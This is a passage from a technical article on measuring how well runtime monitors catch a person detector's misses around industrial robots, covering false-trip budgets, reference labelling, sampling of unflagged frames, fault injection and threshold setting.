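| 1 per eight-hour shift | 0.03% | 0.003% |

Chance catches are negligible at a false-trip rate that a plant would accept, but they matter in studies that use long windows or let the monitor trip often. Suppose a monitor with 360 false trips per hour catches 80% of the misses with a ten-second window. If its false trips are unrelated to the misses, at least one will fall in the window 63% of the time, so the share of misses that it catches other than by chance is (0.80 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63), or about 46%. A tester who doubts that the false trips are random can shift the trip log by, say, ten minutes and count the catches again. Any that remain are due to chance.

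A chance catch protects the worker as well as any other catch if the machine stops in time. But this protection comes from the machine being stopped so often, and it disappears when the plant raises the monitor's threshold to get production going.

Salvi and colleagues included a monitor that flagged images at random, and their scores imply that it caught 51% of the images with a missed object. They also trained two conventional classifiers to predict the detector's mistakes. The decision tree caught 47%, which might have looked like a modest success without the random monitor for comparison, and the naive Bayes model caught 39%. The classifiers needlessly flagged about 21% of all images, compared with 24% for the random monitor.

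### The reference that shows where people were

All these counts depend on knowing that a person was there. In operation nobody knows this for certain, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend recording the sensor data and labelling it afterwards. Annotators usually label images from the detector's own camera, and they tend to overlook the same people as the detector does, such as a worker in grey overalls in front of a grey machine, or one whose head barely shows above a rack. They are more likely to miss these people if a model draws the boxes first and they only correct them.

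If annotators overlook people whom the detector also missed, the monitor's measured coverage can be wrong, and genuine catches can be recorded as false trips. Suppose a detector misses 100 people and the annotators notice 80 of them. The monitor catches 72 of those 80, so its coverage seems to be 90%. It also catches five of the 20 whom the annotators overlooked, so its true coverage is 77%, and the tester has recorded those five catches as false trips. The same error arises if annotators look only at frames in which the detector or the monitor reported something, because they never see the uncaught misses in the other frames.

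An independent reference, such as a different type of sensor or one with a different view, reduces this problem. Hoss describes a test in which a drone with a high-resolution camera hovered over a crossing to check a laser sensor on a parked car. The drone could see road users whom other vehicles hid from the sensor. In a factory hall, a thermal camera or a laser scanner on the ceiling could do the same job. Such a reference misses anything outside its view, such as a person under a mezzanine, and usually relies on software that makes its own mistakes. It may also fail at the same time as the detector, for instance in thick dust. Aligning the two sensors adds errors too, which in the drone test were about 0.1 metres for position and 0.14 metres for timing.

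Worn tags can locate people even when they aren't visible. Outdoors, a satellite receiver with a correction signal can record a continuous path, and testers can interpolate the position for each frame. Indoors, a plant would need radio tags. Both kinds miss anyone not wearing one, and those may be the people who are hardest to detect, such as a visiting contractor in unfamiliar clothing. A tag on a belt also doesn't show posture or an arm stretched out towards the robot.

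In a staged walk, the tester decides in advance who will be where and when, and can ask people to crouch, carry boxes or wear protective suits. The script gives a reliable list of who was present, but a walker may run a second or two late, which matters when the credit window is less than a second. Staged walks leave out every situation the tester did not think of. They also don't show how often each situation occurs in normal work, so they can't supply λ.

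The choice of reference also determines whether a completely hidden person counts as missed. Annotators working from the detector's images won't label a worker behind a stack of pallets, but a tag or a script will show that he is there. Hoss considers it unfair to count people hidden from the sensor as misses when the test covers only the detection software, but reasonable when it also covers the sensor. A safety calculation should include them if the machine could reach them.

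### The same monitor scored by frame and by accident

A simulation avoids the labelling problem, because the simulator knows where everyone is. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, used one to test how far the scoring rule affects the result. They propose three measures. Safety gain (SG) is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the useful work lost because of the monitor. The tester first has to state how much hazard each outcome carries. Since SG and RH add up to the hazard without a monitor, the share removed is

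SG/(SG + RH)

If every dangerous miss carries the same hazard and nothing else carries any, this is the coverage C.

The team used CARLA, an open driving simulator, to simulate a car driving along a city street where a pedestrian suddenly steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes when its detector, YOLOv5, reports a pedestrian in a critical area ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image contrast falls too low, or if detection boxes appear or change implausibly from one frame to the next. The team ran the scene 53 times, each for up to 220 frames, with 12 kinds of image disturbance such as smoke, rain and sun flare, most of them at several strengths.

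| | Scored by frame | Scored by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard without the monitor | errors in 25% of frames | accidents in 15% of runs |
| Share removed by the monitor | 76% | 50% |
| Availability cost | needless alarms in 6.5% of frames | 80% of driving time lost |

The monitor looked good when scored by frame, but it prevented only half of the collisions, probably four out of eight, and the car was stationary for most of the time it could have been driving.

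The two losses differ so much mainly because a stop ended the run. A needless alarm early in a run lost all the frames that followed, but the frame score counted it as only one lost frame. A factory would lose less because a robot arm can restart after a false alarm, but each false alarm would still lose many frames if every stop took a minute to clear. The frame score also counted any detection error, including boxes drawn where there was nobody, so flagging a frame could count as a catch even when the detector had missed no pedestrian.

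Even the accident score is generous, because the team assumed that the car stops completely from one frame to the next. With a realistic braking distance, some of the monitor trips counted as preventing an accident might have come too late. Eight accidents in variations of a single scene are also too few to show how the monitor would perform in other scenes.

The team found a similar gap in a test of drones choosing an emergency landing site. Its monitor rejected 80% of the unsafe candidate sites, but the hazard of the sites finally chosen fell by only about a third, partly because the monitor sometimes rejected a good site when there was no other. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a comparison in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had not.

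Engineers at a plant can count would-be accidents without letting them happen. They can replay each recorded episode with the measured stopping time of their own machine and check whether the arm would have stopped before the worker was within reach.

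## Building a test set with enough real misses

Coverage is the share of dangerous misses that the monitor catches, so a tester has to collect misses before measuring it, and a good detector produces few. To claim 99% coverage with 95% confidence, the tester needs at least 299 separate misses, all of them caught. If a detector misses one person in every 1,000 who approach the machine, collecting that many misses takes about 299,000 approaches.

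The table converts this into time, assuming one cell that runs around the clock with 20 approaches an hour and a reviewer who needs ten seconds to check the recording of each approach.

| Detector misses | Approaches needed | Recording time | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person in 100 | 29,900 | 2 months | 83 hours |
| 1 person in 1,000 | 299,000 | 20 months | 830 hours |
| 1 person in 10,000 | 2,990,000 | 17 years | 8,300 hours |

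Every improvement to the detector therefore makes the monitor harder to test. Recording 20 similar cells at once would cut the recording time from 20 months to one, but not the reviewing time. If engineers retrain the detector, they can run the new version on the old recordings, but it will miss different people, so the reviewers have to look for misses again.

Testers can build the test set with less work by reviewing only part of a recording, staging or selecting hard situations, or creating misses artificially. Each shortcut can bias the coverage figure, sometimes by a factor of two or more.

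### Reviewing recorded operation

A usable monitor rarely raises an alarm, so reviewing only the frames it flagged takes the least work. But if reviewers find 80 detector misses in those frames and check no others, the monitor appears to have caught every miss, even if there were more in the unflagged frames.

In *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran a monitor on a street-scene detector's output for five driving scenarios and checked its alarms by hand. One type of alarm goes off when an object vanishes from one frame to the next anywhere except at the sides of the image. Of 565 of these alarms, 486 (86%) were correct. They did not count the lost objects that raised no alarm, so the monitor's coverage on those scenarios is unknown.

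Reviewers therefore have to look at silent frames too, meaning frames in which the monitor did not trip. There are usually far too many to check, so the reviewers take a random sample and scale up the result. Consider a recording with 1,000 tripped frames and 100,000 silent ones, spaced far enough apart that no two show the same episode. The reviewers check all the tripped frames and find 80 misses. They also check 2,000 silent frames and find 2 misses. Each silent frame that they checked represents 50, so they estimate that the monitor failed to catch 100 misses in all:

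C ≈ 80 / (80 + 100) = 44%

Almost all of the uncertainty in this figure comes from the silent sample, which contained two misses. Finding two misses in 2,000 frames is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from about 12 to about 360 misses among the 100,000 silent frames, so the coverage could be anywhere from 18% to 87%.

The next table shows how the estimate varies from one random sample to another if the silent frames contain 100 misses, making the true coverage 44%.

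| Misses in the sample of 2,000 | How often this happens | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 62% |
| 2 | 27% | 44% |
| 3 | 18% | 35% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 29% or less |

The average of these estimates is 52%, so the method tends to overestimate the fraction of misses the monitor catches. One miss too few in the sample raises the estimate by 17 points, but one too many lowers it by only 10.

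### The same problem in legal search

Lawyers in large court cases have a very similar problem. Each side must hand over its relevant documents, which it finds by running searches over hundreds of thousands of emails. The other side wants to know the recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Relevant documents correspond to misses, returned documents to tripped frames, and discarded documents to silent frames.

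*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives the example of a search that returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and discards 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. The true recall is 25%. If reviewers check 100 documents from each group, the recall estimates average 31%. About one time in twenty, the 100 discarded documents will include no relevant ones, and the search will seem to have found everything. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches have a perverse incentive to keep the sample small, because a small sample is less likely to turn up a document they missed. A supplier that tests its own monitor has the same incentive.

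Webber also asks how reviewers should divide a fixed amount of work. In an example with 5,000 documents to check, spending 20% of the effort on the returned documents and 80% on the discarded ones gave close to the narrowest range for recall, whether the search was good or bad. This split gives a poorer estimate of the share of returned documents that are relevant, which for a monitor is the share of alarms that are genuine.

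A low rate of misses in the silent sample can still mean many misses overall if the silent set is large. In an Illinois patent dispute, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (FindLaw), one company handed over 54 emails after a repeated search. It then checked 2,397 of the documents that the search had passed over and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. Parties sometimes agree to stop searching if this rate is below a benchmark such as 2%. But the set of passed-over documents had grown to 662,502, so the court's special master, Philip Favro, estimated in July 2023 that about 530 relevant ones remained in it. That is about ten times as many as the company had handed over in that round, which implies a recall of about 9%.

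One further query then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. Favro therefore doubted the sample and ordered the company to review the results of another query. But the 28 documents are weak evidence against the sample. A random sample of 2,397 from a pile that size would contain none of 28 particular documents about nine times in ten, and the two relevant documents it did contain had already implied that there were hundreds more. In the factory example, the corresponding rate is 0.1%, which sounds low even though more than half of the misses get past the monitor.

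ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR* advises lawyers who review documents with software to work backwards from the recall they want to show. They first calculate how many relevant documents can remain among the discarded ones at that recall, then what fraction of the discarded documents that is, and then how large a sample they need to show that the actual fraction is lower. If a sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains no more than seven relevant ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.33% of the discarded documents are relevant.

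The same steps show how much review it takes to establish high coverage. If the monitor caught 80 misses, nine uncaught ones are enough to bring coverage below 90%. To show with 95% confidence that 100,000 silent frames contain fewer than nine misses, the reviewers would have to check about 28,000 of those frames and find no misses.

### Mistakes and shortcuts in the review

Here too, overlooked misses make the monitor look better than it is. If the reviewers in the factory example overlooked half of the misses in the silent frames, a typical estimate would rise from 44% to 62%. The test manager can measure how often this happens by mixing frames with known misses into the review and counting how many the reviewers report. The known misses should be as hard to see as the real ones.

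Pooling can cut the number of images that reviewers have to look at. The method comes from disease control, where a laboratory mixes samples from several individuals and tests the mixture. Anirudh and Turaga (2014) applied it to pedestrian detectors in *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector*. They cut images into patches and kept the patches in which the detector had reported nobody. Usually about 1% to 5% of these showed a pedestrian, and they concluded that random sampling severely underestimates such a small share.

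In their version, a reviewer looks at two patches blended into one picture and says whether there is a pedestrian in it. The reviewer continues until a fixed number n of pictures have contained one. If that takes T pictures, each made from s patches, the estimated share of patches with a pedestrian is

p = 1 − (1 − n/T)^(1/s)

If each picture contains two patches and the second pedestrian appears in the 40th picture, the estimated fraction of patches containing a pedestrian is p = 1 − (1 − 2/40)^(1/2), or about 2.5%. The estimates were too low on crowded street scenes from a moving camera, where it was hard to cut the image into patches that each held at most one person.

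Pooling saves viewing time, but it doesn't make a small count more informative. At one miss per 1,000 silent frames, a reviewer who sees two frames at once would need to view about 1,000 pictures, instead of 2,000, to find two misses. The coverage estimate would still depend on two misses, so its uncertainty range would be about as wide as before.

### Staging hard situations

Testers can collect misses much faster by recreating the situations in which the detector fails. The Fraunhofer detector missed about a quarter of the people in its deliberately hard test set. At that rate, testers need only about 1,200 labelled people to collect 299 misses. The obvious situations to stage are the Fraunhofer team's three groups of misses (hidden people, unusual poses and unusual clothing), along with poor or changing light.

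Four postures, three degrees of occlusion, three sets of clothing and three lighting conditions make 108 situations, so five people acting out each one gives 540 walks. The five people should differ in height and build, and each should adopt the postures in their own way. Ten walks by the same person in the same pose are close to a single test, much like 300 frames of one crouching worker.

The people who built the monitor are a poor choice to write the list. They designed it with particular failures in mind, so they are most likely to stage those. A shift supervisor or a cleaner may know of situations that never occurred to the engineers.

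### Weighting the results

A staged test set contains each situation as often as the testers chose to include it. To turn the results into a coverage figure for the plant, the tester sorts the misses into strata, which are groups that share a condition, and calculates the coverage c_s in each stratum s. The figure for the plant is the weighted sum

C = Σ w_s c_s

where w_s is the share of the detector's dangerous misses in operation that fall into stratum s. The weights add up to 1.

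Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the misses in dim light and 30% of the misses in which a carried box partly hides the worker. If the test set has equal numbers of each kind, the monitor catches 60% of its misses. If 10% of the misses in the plant happen in dim light and 90% involve a box, the monitor catches 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 36%, of the misses there.

The weights are shares of misses, which can be very different from shares of frames or approaches. In the month shown in the table, the detector misses about one person per 1,000 approaches.

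| | Dim light | Partly hidden by a box |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches per month | 10,000 | 500 |
| Chance of a miss per approach | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| Misses per month | 1 | 9 |
| Share of misses (w) | 10% | 90% |
| Monitor's coverage (c) | 90% | 30% |

About 95% of the approaches happen in dim light, but only a tenth of the misses do. A tester who weighted each lighting condition by its share of approaches instead of its share of misses would estimate that the monitor catches 87% of misses rather than 36%.

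One way to estimate the weights is to count how often each condition in the table occurs, multiply by the chance of a miss in that condition, and divide by the total. Counting conditions is easy because any few thousand recorded approaches will do, whether or not they include a miss. The chance of a miss is easy to measure only where the detector often fails. A few hundred walks with a box will produce several misses, but a few hundred walks in dim light will probably produce none. If the true chance in dim light were 0.05% instead of 0.01%, there would be five such misses a month, and the coverage would be 51%. The tester therefore still needs a large volume of data for the common conditions that the detector handles well.

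The other way to estimate the weights is to sort a sample of real misses from recorded operation. If 18 of 20 involve a box, the estimated weight is 90%, but with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Coverage could then be between 31% and 49%, even if the coverage in each stratum were known exactly. The sample also has to include misses from frames where the monitor raised no alarm. Because the monitor does well in dim light, a tester who sampled only caught misses would put the dim-light share at about 25% and estimate coverage at 45%.

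Wrong weights change the result only if coverage differs between strata, and the error grows with that difference. If coverage is 90% in one stratum and 30% in another, moving ten percentage points of weight from one to the other changes the result by six points. A tester who can't defend any particular weights can claim the coverage of the worst stratum, 30% here, as a lower bound for any mix of the strata in the test.

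The 36% catch rate can't safely be extended to situations unlike any of those staged, such as a worker lying on the floor after a fall. If one miss in ten is of this kind and the tester assumes the monitor catches none of them, the rate drops to 32%. Reviewing random silent frames also helps here, because it can turn up situations that nobody thought of staging.

Conditions that people can name may also differ from the ones that matter to the network. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) divide the possible images into classes by analysing the trained network, then use those classes in a statistical test of how often the network makes errors. Their example is obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. In a plant, software could sort recorded frames into such classes without anyone labelling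 light or posture. But the method estimates the error rate of a network that classifies images, so a tester would have to adapt it to a person detector and its monitor.

### Mining recordings for hard cases

Software can search months of recordings for frames that probably contain a miss. It might look for people whose track ends in the middle of the hall, or for places where a laser scanner detects something the size of a person and the person detector detects nothing. The misses it finds happened during normal work, unlike staged cases.

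The search for misses must use different clues from the monitor. If the monitor raises an alarm when a track ends in the middle of the hall, and engineers search for misses the same way, they will collect mostly misses that the monitor catches, and its coverage will look close to 100%. Coverage will also look too high if both use the detector's low-confidence candidate boxes. If the monitor uses only the camera, the laser scanner is a better way to find misses.

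Even with a suitable clue, the selected frames don't show how many misses the other frames contain. Importance sampling deals with this by choosing frames for review at random, with a higher probability for frames that seem more likely to contain a miss. Each miss found then counts 1/π times, where π is the probability that its frame would be selected. For the 100,000 silent frames above, the reviewers might proceed as follows.

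1. The scanner disagrees with the detector in 5,000 of the frames. The reviewers select each of these with a probability of 20%, or about 1,000 in all.
2. They select each of the other 95,000 with a probability of 1%, or about 950.
3. Each miss from the first group counts five times, and each miss from the second group counts 100 times.

If 90 of the 100 uncaught misses are in the first group, the reviewers should find about 18 of them, which gives an estimate of 90. They will probably find none in the second group, so they will estimate coverage at 80/170, or 47%. This is close to the true 44%, and it will vary much less from one review to the next than an estimate from plain random sampling, for about the same amount of work.

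About one time in ten, though, the reviewers will find one of the ten misses in the second group. That miss counts 100 times, so the estimate falls to about 30%. A cautious tester also gains little from finding no miss in 950 frames, because that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 300 misses in the second group, which would put the coverage at 17%.

Separate evidence about the scanner would help the cautious tester. If staged tests show that it detects at least 80% of the people whom the detector misses, the 90 misses in the first group are at least 80% of the total. There are then at most about 112 uncaught misses, and the coverage is at least 42%, apart from the sampling error in the 90. The argument fails if the scanner and the camera fail to detect the same people in the plant, for instance because a rack hides them from both.

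### Fault injection in computer hardware

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers also have too few failures to test with, because good hardware rarely breaks. They cause faults on purpose, for instance by changing a value in memory while a program runs, and record whether the computer's error detection reacts. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe such a test by four sets:

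- the faults that the tester injects (F)
- the activity of the system, meaning the data on which it is working at the time (A)
- the readouts that the tester collects (R)
- the measures that the tester calculates from them (M)

The main measure is coverage as a function of time. If the mechanism has reacted within time t in N(t) of n experiments, the estimate is

C(t) = N(t)/n

A tester of a runtime monitor would read this at the end of the credit window.

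An injected fault sometimes has no effect, for instance because the program never reads the changed value. Arlat and colleagues leave such experiments out when they measure how well the system handles errors. Likewise, if a tester darkens an image and the detector still finds the worker, there is no miss and the image doesn't belong in the coverage calculation.

Fault injection can reveal design mistakes in a protection mechanism, and almost any fault that triggers the mechanism is useful for that. Using it to predict how well the mechanism will work in service is far more demanding. For this, Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both the faults and the activity at random from those expected in operation, to keep the bias small.

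Coverage depends on what the system is doing as well as on the fault. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson injected faults into a microprocessor and found that the share of undetected errors could differ by more than five percentage points depending on the program's input. For a mechanism that detects 95% of errors, losing five points would double the number it misses. They also propose a way to predict coverage for one input from experiments with another.

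Stratified sampling is established in this field too. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat, 1996) deals with mechanisms that catch nearly all faults, so a tester may inject thousands and see only a few go uncaught. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) checks the usual normal approximation for confidence limits on stratified results and develops methods that don't need it.

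A learned detector is a harder case because nobody has a catalogue of its faults to draw from. Its misses come from combinations of posture, light, clothing and background. The best guide to how often each combination occurs is a record of real misses, which the tester lacks.

### Deleted boxes

The simplest way to create an artificial miss is to delete the box around a person from the detector's output or the reference labels. The tester then checks whether the monitor trips. In the first of their two tests, Chen and colleagues deleted 112 objects from the labels of KITTI, a public collection of street scenes. The monitor reported 109 of them (97%) and raised 10 false alarms.

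The result is weak evidence about real misses, because the deletions are easy for this monitor to detect. The monitor compares each frame with the one before. In labelled data, every object has an accurate box up to the frame in which the tester deletes it, so the loss is abrupt. A real detector may never find a crouching worker, so the monitor has no earlier box to compare and can't report a loss. If a third of a detector's misses were of this kind, coverage would be only about 65% even if the monitor caught 97% of the rest. A real detector may also lose an object near the edge of the image, where the monitor accepts losses as normal.

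Chen and colleagues also changed the labels of 180 objects to the wrong class, and the monitor reported all 180. But the check compares an object's labels in successive frames, so in the Fraunhofer cell it couldn't flag a worker whom the detector labels as a vehicle from the start.

For other monitors, deleting boxes makes coverage look too low. A monitor that uses the image or the network's internal activity receives the same input whether or not the tester deletes a box, so it would trip on a deleted box only by coincidence. A tester might conclude that it was useless.

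Deleting boxes is still a good way to find mistakes in the monitor's software or to check that the stop signal reaches the machine in time. Testers can get closer to a coverage figure by copying the patterns of real misses. They can delete a person's boxes from the moment the person enters the hall, or for as long as recorded misses typically last, and leave in the weak and misplaced boxes that real detectors often produce.

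### Corrupted and simulated images

Testers can instead cause misses by altering the image, for example by adding blur, noise or darkness, or by pasting a picture of a crate in front of a worker. The detector itself produces these misses, so a monitor that watches the network's activity has something to react to.

The monitor may react to the alteration in an image rather than to the detector's miss. A test set of images with heavy noise would have given the OOD monitor in the runway experiment 100% coverage, because it flagged all of them. The monitor of Hashemi and colleagues hardly reacted to faint noise, so it would probably have scored very low on faintly noisy images. Each result applies to one kind of noise, and its relevance to the plant depends on how many of the plant's misses come from similar noise.

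Local changes are probably closer to what happens in a factory. Pasting a crate over a worker's legs leaves the rest of the image unchanged, much as a real crate would. But the pasted crate may have sharp edges or the wrong shadow, which could trip a monitor sensitive to such details. To check for this, the tester can paste the same crate next to the worker, where it hides nothing. If the monitor trips just as often when the detector still finds the worker, it is responding to the crate.

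One photograph can produce hundreds of altered copies, but they don't count as hundreds of separate misses. A photograph of a worker in grey overalls in front of a grey machine shows the same situation at ten levels of blur. Testers who need 299 misses should count original scenes rather than altered copies.

A simulator can show scenes that would be dangerous to stage with real people. But its images differ from those of the plant's cameras, so the detector may miss people in the simulator whom it would find in the hall, and vice versa. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs may flag every image from the simulator and get 100% coverage only because the images are simulated.

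Engineers can check how well simulated misses represent real ones by rebuilding some recorded misses in the simulator, running the detector and monitor on both versions, and comparing the results case by case. If the monitor caught 25 of 50 recorded misses but 45 of the 50 rebuilt ones, the simulated misses are much easier to catch than those in the plant. Catching 28 of the rebuilt ones would be encouraging, but 50 cases are too few to rule out a difference of about ten points. The same comparison works for deleted boxes and altered images. Because it requires real misses, testers need to review some recorded operation whichever method they use.

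## Fixing the false-trip rate and reading coverage at it

A monitor that trips continuously catches every miss, so the tester should first decide how many false trips are acceptable at the plant. The tester should then find the threshold that stays within that limit, and only then count the misses the monitor catches.

### From trips per shift to alarms per frame

Plant managers think in stops per shift and minutes of lost production. If a restart takes two minutes, one false trip per eight-hour shift costs about 0.4% of the running time. A monitor scores frames, so the tester has to convert the budget. For B false trips in H hours and a camera running at f frames per second,

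allowed false-alarm rate per frame = B / (3,600 × f × H)

If every alarm trips the machine, allowing one false trip per shift at ten frames a second gives the earlier limit of about 3.5 false alarms per million frames. The Fraunhofer cell has three ceiling cameras. If an alarm on any of them stops the arm, the limit for each falls to about 1.2 per million.

At 10 frames per second, a monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of frames produces 360 false alarms an hour. If each one stopped the arm for a minute, the arm would run for an average of ten seconds between stops and stand still for 86% of the shift.

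The conversion assumes that false alarms are isolated, but they often come in bursts. Sunlight on a lens for 20 seconds may cause 200 alarms in a row but only one trip. If this happens once in a shift, the monitor meets a limit of one trip per shift, even though it raises 200 times as many alarms as the conversion allows. The per-frame figure is useful for ruling out hopeless monitors, but the tester should replay the recording through the stop logic and count trips.

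How much a trip disrupts work also depends on how the machine restarts. SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) describes settings that let a guarded machine restart as soon as the area is clear, after a set delay, or only when an operator presses a reset button. A plant that requires the reset button may tolerate far fewer false trips. With immediate restart, the machine stops and starts repeatedly when scores hover near the threshold. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) discusses this chattering for a monitor on an air taxi's person detector.

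### Counting operating hours

The false-trip budget should count operating hours, meaning hours in which the machine would have been running without the monitor. Suppose a plant records for 24 hours but runs the arm for only one eight-hour shift, and the monitor trips falsely three times in that shift. Dividing by 24 hours gives one false trip per eight hours, when the actual rate was three per eight operating hours.

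Some false trips cause no downtime because the machine was already stopped. In the Fraunhofer cell, the arm stops whenever the detector reports a person, so a false alarm about a shadow makes no difference if the detector has already found a worker beside it. The tester can exclude such trips from the false-trip rate, but must then also exclude the hours when the arm stood still. A trip should still count if it keeps the arm from restarting after the worker leaves, or if someone has to press a reset button.

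The rate of dangerous misses, λ, needs the same denominator. A stopped arm cannot reach anyone, so a miss during a stop is not dangerous.

### Setting the threshold

The tester can set the threshold without looking at a single miss.

1. Record normal operation, with workers and deliveries, on different shifts and in different weather. Remove any dangerous misses.
2. Replay the record at various thresholds, count the false trips, and choose a threshold that stays well inside the budget.
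3. Freeze the threshold, the stop logic and the software versions.
4. Count false trips on fresh recordings from other days.
5. Run the frozen monitor on a separate set of misses and count the catches.

The first four steps need little labelling, because reviewers can find every false trip by checking only the moments when the monitor tripped. Estimating coverage also requires searching the frames where it didn't trip. Normal hours are plentiful, and this order leaves every recorded miss available for the last step.

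*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) uses a similar order for a monitor on simulated self-driving cars. A network learns to reproduce camera images from normal driving, and a large difference between an image and its copy serves as a warning. The paper fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these differences and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the distribution lies above it. For example, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame puts the threshold at about 0.065. The same curve puts the threshold for 3.5 alarms per million frames at about 0.10, but too few normal frames score that high to check whether the curve still fits there.

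They suggest 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 frames as acceptable false-alarm rates. Even the stricter rate would give about 29 false alarms in an eight-hour shift at ten frames a second. They also drove the cars in normal conditions to count false alarms in practice, and collected 122,432 images, or about 3.4 hours at that frame rate.

A tester who distrusts fitted curves can set the threshold just above the highest score in the record. The monitor then has no false trips on that record, but this doesn't show how it will do on the next one. If conditions stay the same, a new record of equal length has an even chance of containing a higher score, so the fourth step needs data that was not used in the second.

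### How many hours confirm the rate

Suppose false trips occur independently at a steady rate r per operating hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To claim at most one false trip per eight hours with 95% confidence, the tester needs a T so long that a monitor at exactly that rate would get through without a false trip only 5% of the time:

e^(−T/8) = 0.05, so T = 8 × ln 20 ≈ 24 hours

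Three shifts without a false trip are therefore enough. Even with no false trips, the 3.4 hours of simulated driving would only have shown that the rate was below about seven per shift.

A monitor tuned to produce exactly one false trip per shift will almost certainly fail this test. Its true rate must be lower than that to pass, though a longer test that tolerates a few false trips reduces the margin needed. The last column of the table shows how low the true rate must be for the monitor to pass nine times in ten.

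| False trips allowed in the test | Operating hours needed | True rate for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | one per 228 hours |
| 1 | 38 | one per 71 hours |
| 2 | 50 | one per 46 hours |
| 5 | 84 | one per 27 hours |
| 10 | 136 | one per 19 hours |

With only 24 hours of fresh data, the tester has to choose a very cautious threshold, which lowers coverage. Recording another 60 hours takes little effort compared with collecting more misses.

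The tester must choose the row before starting. If the tester plans for 24 hours but will extend to 38 if there is one false trip, a monitor that averages exactly one false trip per shift has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that chance.

The weak part of the calculation is its assumption that the false-trip rate is steady. If low sun through the loading door causes false trips on clear afternoons, 24 hours recorded in an overcast week will miss them. The hours should come from many different days.

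### Tuning the threshold on the test misses

Choosing the threshold by how many misses it catches instead tends to push false trips above the allowed rate. *DeepGuard* (2021) tested several thresholds for another monitor on simulated self-driving cars, one that scores how badly a network reproduces the camera image. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate caught almost nothing, so the paper used the one for 5%, which gives 1,800 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second. The 5% threshold may suit a comparison of monitors, but the 1% result is more relevant to a factory, where even a 1% false-alarm rate is far too high.

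If a tester tunes the threshold on a set of misses and reports coverage on the same misses, the figure is partly a product of the tuning. A tester who lowers the threshold until the monitor catches 27 of 30 misses will report 90% coverage however good or bad the monitor is. On new misses from the same source, such a threshold catches about 87% on average, and this way of tuning doesn't limit the number of false trips.

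The bias is larger when the tester also picks the best of many designs. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of a monitor, varying the smoothing and the network layers, and all of them keep to the budget and truly catch 80% of misses. If their catches are independent, the best of the 20 will more often than not catch at least 28 of the 30 test misses, or 93%. Similar versions tend to catch the same misses, so the real inflation is usually smaller. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing among the versions on one set of misses and scoring the winner on another. Learned failure predictors need a third set for training.

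### Requiring several alarms in a row

A common way to reduce false trips is to stop the machine only after several consecutive alarms. Safety laser scanners already work like this. SICK's scanner reacts only after detecting an object in a set number of successive scans, from 2 to 16, so that insects and weld sparks don't stop the machine. The recommended setting is 2 scans for fixed machines in clean surroundings, 4 for mobile ones and 8 in dust.

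If a monitor raises false alarms independently on a share q of frames, a run of k alarms starts at about q^k of frames. At q = 1%, requiring three alarms in a row cuts false trips from thousands per shift to about one every three or four shifts. In practice, though, false alarms usually last for several frames, because a cause such as sunlight is still there a tenth of a second later. The third column below assumes that 1% of frames still raise a false alarm, but that each alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame.

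| Alarms required in a row | False trips per shift, independent alarms | False trips per shift, persistent alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,900 | 288 | none |
| 2 | 29 | 259 | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 0.3 | 233 | 0.2 s |
| 10 | practically none | 112 | 0.9 s |

The rule works very well against false trips caused by random flicker, but badly against those caused by anything that stays in view. A tester can't tell from the per-frame rate which kind a monitor produces, so they have to replay real recordings with the rule switched on.

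The rule also delays every catch. Going from 2 to 8 scans of 40 milliseconds each adds 0.24 seconds, in which a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.38 metres. SICK tells users to increase the scanner's distance from the hazard accordingly. Omron's specification for one safety scanner lists response times from 80 milliseconds with two scans to 680 milliseconds with up to 17. At the same walking speed, the worker covers almost a metre in the extra time.

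For a monitor, the delay uses up part of the credit window. When the detector loses the worker at 2 metres, seven frames remain in which a trip still helps. Suppose the monitor flags each of those frames with a probability of 80%, independently. If one alarm is enough, the monitor almost always trips in time. If the rule requires three alarms in a row, the probability of tripping in time is 87%, and it falls to 61% if processing uses up three of the seven frames. When the detector loses a worker at 1 metre, only one frame remains, so a rule that requires two or more alarms can never catch that miss.

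The rule can still be worthwhile, because it allows a lower threshold for each frame. To check whether it is, the tester compares the monitor with and without the rule at the same number of false trips per shift.

Averaging the scores of the last few frames, as *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* does to suppress single-frame outliers, involves the same trade.

### How few trips are genuine

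Even a monitor that keeps to its budget will seem to be wrong nearly all the time. If r is the rate of false trips, the share of trips that respond to a dangerous miss is

λC / (λC + r)

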